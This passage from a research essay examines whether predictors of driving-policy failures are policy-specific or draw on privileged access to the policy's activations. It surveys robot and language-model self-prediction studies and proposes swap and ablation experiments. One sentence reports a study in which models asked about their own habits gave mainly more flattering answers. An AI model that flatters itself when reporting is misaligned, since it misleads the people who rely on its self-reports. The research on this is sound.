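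The disagreement is partly about how much the labels contribute, which engineers could measure by counting how many the probe needs. If the activations before failures form a tight cluster far from all the others, one labeled example from each group might be enough to train the probe, because the policy's activations already separate failures from successes. If failures are scattered among successes and the probe needs thousands of labels to find a boundary, much more of the distinction comes from the labels. But if a probe on another network's activations does equally well with equally few labels, the cluster probably reflects a property of the scene rather than anything particular to the policy.

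Even a tight cluster wouldn't show that the policy uses the distinction. A blood test can detect an infection in someone who feels well. The information is in their body, but they can't act on it until they learn the result.

### Exchanging predictors between policies

To test specificity, researchers could train predictors for two policies with different weaknesses and then exchange them. Let Aᵢⱼ be the AUROC of a predictor trained on policy i's failures and tested on policy j's. The average loss from the exchange is

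S = ½ [(A₁₁ − A₂₁) + (A₂₂ − A₁₂)]

Suppose the results are as follows:

| Predictor trained on | Tested on policy 1 | Tested on policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1's failures | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Policy 2's failures | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Here S is 0.04. The formula compares predictors only within a column, so S isn't affected if one policy's failures are easier to predict. The average AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.80, and guessing would give 0.5, so nearly nine-tenths of what the predictors learned applies to both policies.

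Both policies should run on the same recorded scenes. If each drives by itself, they end up in different situations, and a predictor swapped from one policy to the other may do worse just because the scenes are unfamiliar.

The policies also need to fail in different scenes. Suppose each fails in 100 of 1,000 scenes, and 80 of these scenes are the same. A perfect predictor of the first policy's failures would then have an AUROC of 0.89 on the second's, so the exchange would lower the AUROC by only 0.11. Researchers can get a clearer result from the 40 scenes in which exactly one policy fails. On those scenes, the same predictor would have an AUROC of 1 for the first policy and 0 for the second, while a predictor of general difficulty should score about 0.5 for both.

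Suitable driving policies exist. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), a simple car-following rule and a policy that plans along a graph of lanes each failed in 51.43% of tests, but only the rule's collisions were spread evenly over the front, side and rear of the car. In the simulations of *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020), about half of all failures were specific to the planner, meaning that a change to that planner would have avoided them.

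Other failures would not suit the experiment because different models share them. The driving models in *Fail2Drive* (2026) consistently failed when they met unfamiliar obstacles in simulation, typically because they kept following the lane instead of stopping. Even a predictor that had learned one model's failures perfectly would probably work for the others too.

I know of no driving study that exchanges predictors in this way, though one may exist. The closest robot experiment is in *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Its detector uses camera images and the policy's planned actions, but not the policy's activations. A video model predicts a compressed representation of the scene after the planned actions, and a second network uses the sequence of these predictions to estimate whether the attempt will fail.

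They trained detectors on three policies that controlled the same robot arm, then tested some of them on another policy's attempts:

| Policy tested | AUROC, detector trained on the same policy | AUROC, detector trained on another policy |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.93 | 0.94 (trained on π0.5) |
| ACT | 0.93 | 0.92 (trained on SmolVLA) |
| π0.5 | 0.87 | 0.56 (trained on ACT) |
| SmolVLA | 0.79 | 0.67 (trained on π0.5) |

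Swapping detectors between ACT and π0.5 lowered performance by 0.15 on average, but the whole drop came from using ACT's detector on π0.5, where it did barely better than guessing. The detector trained on π0.5 predicted ACT's failures as well as ACT's own detector did.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5's ability to recover explains the difference. In one task, the robot had to pick up a toy lion and then a banana. If ACT missed the lion, the attempt might fail, but π0.5 could pick up the banana and go back for the lion. A detector trained only on ACT had probably seen few such recoveries and could mistake them for failures. Predicting a policy's failures therefore partly requires knowing which mistakes it can correct. However, each policy produced its own attempts, so some of the detector's drop in performance may come from unfamiliar movements other than recoveries.

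Testing transfer in only one direction can be misleading, as these results show. Huang and colleagues interpret the transfer of their detector ActProbe from GR00T to π0.5 as evidence of a failure signal that doesn't depend on the policy. Its scores were above 0.5, which shows that the two policies share some of the signal. But measuring the part specific to each policy would require comparing ActProbe with a detector trained on π0.5, then repeating the test from π0.5 to GR00T.

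To test whether a policy has privileged access to information about its own failures, researchers can train two probes to predict those failures, one on the policy's own activations and one on those of a second policy, which serves as an outside observer. Each policy needs its own probe because an internal predictor can't be moved directly from one policy to another. Language-model researchers have already run this experiment.

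### Language models that predict themselves

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access in language models as mixed. The best-known positive result is from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). Models were asked to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the answer's second character or whether it would favor a short-term option. They had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

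They fine-tuned one model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and a second model on the same facts about the first. If both relied only on these facts, the first model should have had no advantage on new prompts. To make sure that any advantage didn't just reflect greater ability, Binder and colleagues also reversed the roles:

| What the models predicted | Accuracy of self-prediction | Accuracy of the other model |
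|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether a hint or objection would sway Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

As an outside observer predicting Llama 70B's behavior, GPT-4o levelled off at about 35% accuracy after 10,000 examples. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on a different model's answers. Its self-predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, although it had seen no examples of predicting the new behavior.

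They suggest that a model internally simulates its answer and then reads off the property in question. This would explain why the models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a long text is hard to simulate in one step. It may also explain the last row of the table, because predicting the effect of an objection requires simulating more than one answer.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) argues that this design doesn't fully control for differences between the models. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its judgements may fit its own behavior best even if it has no special access. The fairest comparison is therefore with a nearly identical model.

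Song and colleagues tested 21 open language models, including copies that differed only in their random starting weights. For pairs of sentences, they measured which sentence a model considered more probable and separately asked it which was better English. If a model had privileged access to its own internal state, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-identical copy. The researchers found no such advantage, and even within one model the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. An experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result.

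The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Song and colleagues used models without special training, and Binder and colleagues found that self-prediction was poor before fine-tuning. A model may have access to internal information but need training before it can report it. A driving experiment could use Song and colleagues' control by training a second copy of the policy from a different random start as the observer.

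### Predicting whether an answer is correct

A driving policy has little need to predict its own plan, because the plan is already available. Predicting its failures is more like asking a language model whether its answer will be correct. The evidence that models have privileged access is weaker for judging correctness than for predicting their own outputs.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama3-70B would answer exam questions correctly. Llama3-70B's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B's were right 78.2% of the time. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2.5-72B's greater knowledge of the subject matter.

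A smaller model trained on the combined records of eight language models was, on average, 2.2 percentage points more accurate than versions trained separately on each model's record. Much of the skill therefore seems to be recognising what language models in general tend to get wrong. The same approach might work in driving, where records from several policies could give an input-only predictor more failures to learn from, but could also make it less specific to any one policy.

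*Masked by Consensus* explains how such shared difficulty can hide privileged access. Its probes used a model's activations as it processed a question to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. Pairs of language models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe on another model's activations could do well by predicting that model's success instead of the target's.

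The study therefore also tested the probes, without retraining them, on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on the target's own activations now had a small advantage, which was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC in a test with four models and two question sets. They had no advantage in mathematics. This difference makes sense if success on a factual question depends on whether a particular model has stored the fact, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem itself rather than on the model.

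Driving failures could divide in a similar way. A crowded junction is like a difficult maths problem, since it is hard for most policies. A policy's trouble with trailers may be more like a missing fact, caused by gaps in its training data. Access to activations should help more in predicting the second kind of failure, provided the policy's features distinguish trailers from more familiar objects.

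### Knowing one's habits

A warning may also be about how often a policy fails in a given type of situation. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this kind of self-knowledge in twelve language-model setups, some using recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. For example, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure in each of several subjects, then asked the model to predict these rates.

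The table shows how closely different predictions followed the measured rates:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked the same about AI systems in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

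The models' answers seem to reflect a general idea of how AI systems behave. Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's predictions correlated almost as well with other models' behavior (0.25) as with its own (0.27). Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering. Larger models were no better at identifying their own habits, and fine-tuning a model on its past behavior also changed the behavior it was supposed to predict.

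*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a positive result from a different kind of test, which measures whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its answer to a changed question. In all five model families, a model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when those models were very capable. A model's explanation may reveal which considerations influenced a particular answer, even if the model can't estimate how it usually behaves.

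Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason for this difference. The network computes a single answer in one pass, so information about that answer is somewhere inside it, but no single pass contains a failure rate across many situations. VAD likewise computes one plan at a time and does not store the outcomes of earlier plans. A probe might detect a conflict between the current plan and a cyclist, but there is little reason to expect the activations to contain the policy's failure rate at junctions.

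### From language models to controllers

These results may not carry over to driving. In the language experiments, the outside observer was usually another capable model that could interpret the question about as well as the first. An outside predictor of driving failures often has to learn from raw images and a few hundred failures, so access to the policy's features may give a larger advantage. However, another driving network's features might help just as much.

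Also, an exam answer is right or wrong as soon as the model has written it, whereas a collision can depend on what a cyclist does two seconds after the policy has planned its path. Neither the policy nor the observer has this information when predicting a failure, which limits the accuracy of both and may hide a small difference between them.

Most controllers can't answer questions about themselves either. VAD learned from recordings of human driving and outputs only a path, whereas a language model may have read a lot about how AI systems behave. Researchers need a probe and outside labels to test what VAD's activations contain, which again raises the question of whose knowledge the probe reveals.

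### How the driving evidence does on the four tests

The driving predictors do well on accuracy, but few studies have tested them for anything more demanding:

| Predictor | Accurate? | Specific to the policy? | Privileged access? | Used by the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-only predictor of Hecker and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | No, it sees only what an outsider could see | No |
| Probes of Advani and colleagues on VAD | Yes overall, but not for heading errors in sharp turns | Not tested | No clear gain over the car's state and the plan | Not tested |
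| RiskMonitor on VAD and UniAD | Yes | Not tested | Possible, but the study lacks a trained output-based comparison | Not tested |
| Ensembles of Grewal and colleagues on damaged policies | Yes | No, they apparently scored images from drives by other policies | No | No |
| Critiques of Counterfactual VLA | Not measured as predictions | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, the model revises its plan |

Hecker and colleagues could have tested whether their predictor was specific to its policy by training a second policy on different roads and swapping the two policies' predictors. The ensembles suggest that a predictor can be accurate without being specific to one policy.

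The evidence on privileged access is incomplete. RiskMonitor's success with undetected objects is the most promising sign of such access, but a different driving network's activations might have been enough to identify the same dangerous scenes. Training RiskMonitor on UniAD's activations to predict VAD's collisions would test this, especially in scenes where only one of the two policies fails.

Counterfactual VLA acts on criticism that may not be accurate, but a policy can also fail to use accurate information. In one *Fail2Drive* scene, the driving model TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive at full speed. A probe could probably have predicted the resulting collision from information the policy already had.

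To find out whether a policy uses a warning, researchers have to change the signal and watch how the car drives. If v is the direction in the activations h that a linear probe reads, scaled to length 1, they can remove it with

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Mahato and Ren mention earlier work of this kind, known as amnesic probing, and recommend caution about what a probe shows without it. If removing the signal makes the car brake later for a cyclist, and removing a random direction of the same size does not, the policy probably relied on that signal. If the car drives exactly as before, the policy may still be using a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network, so researchers would need to repeat the test at several layers.
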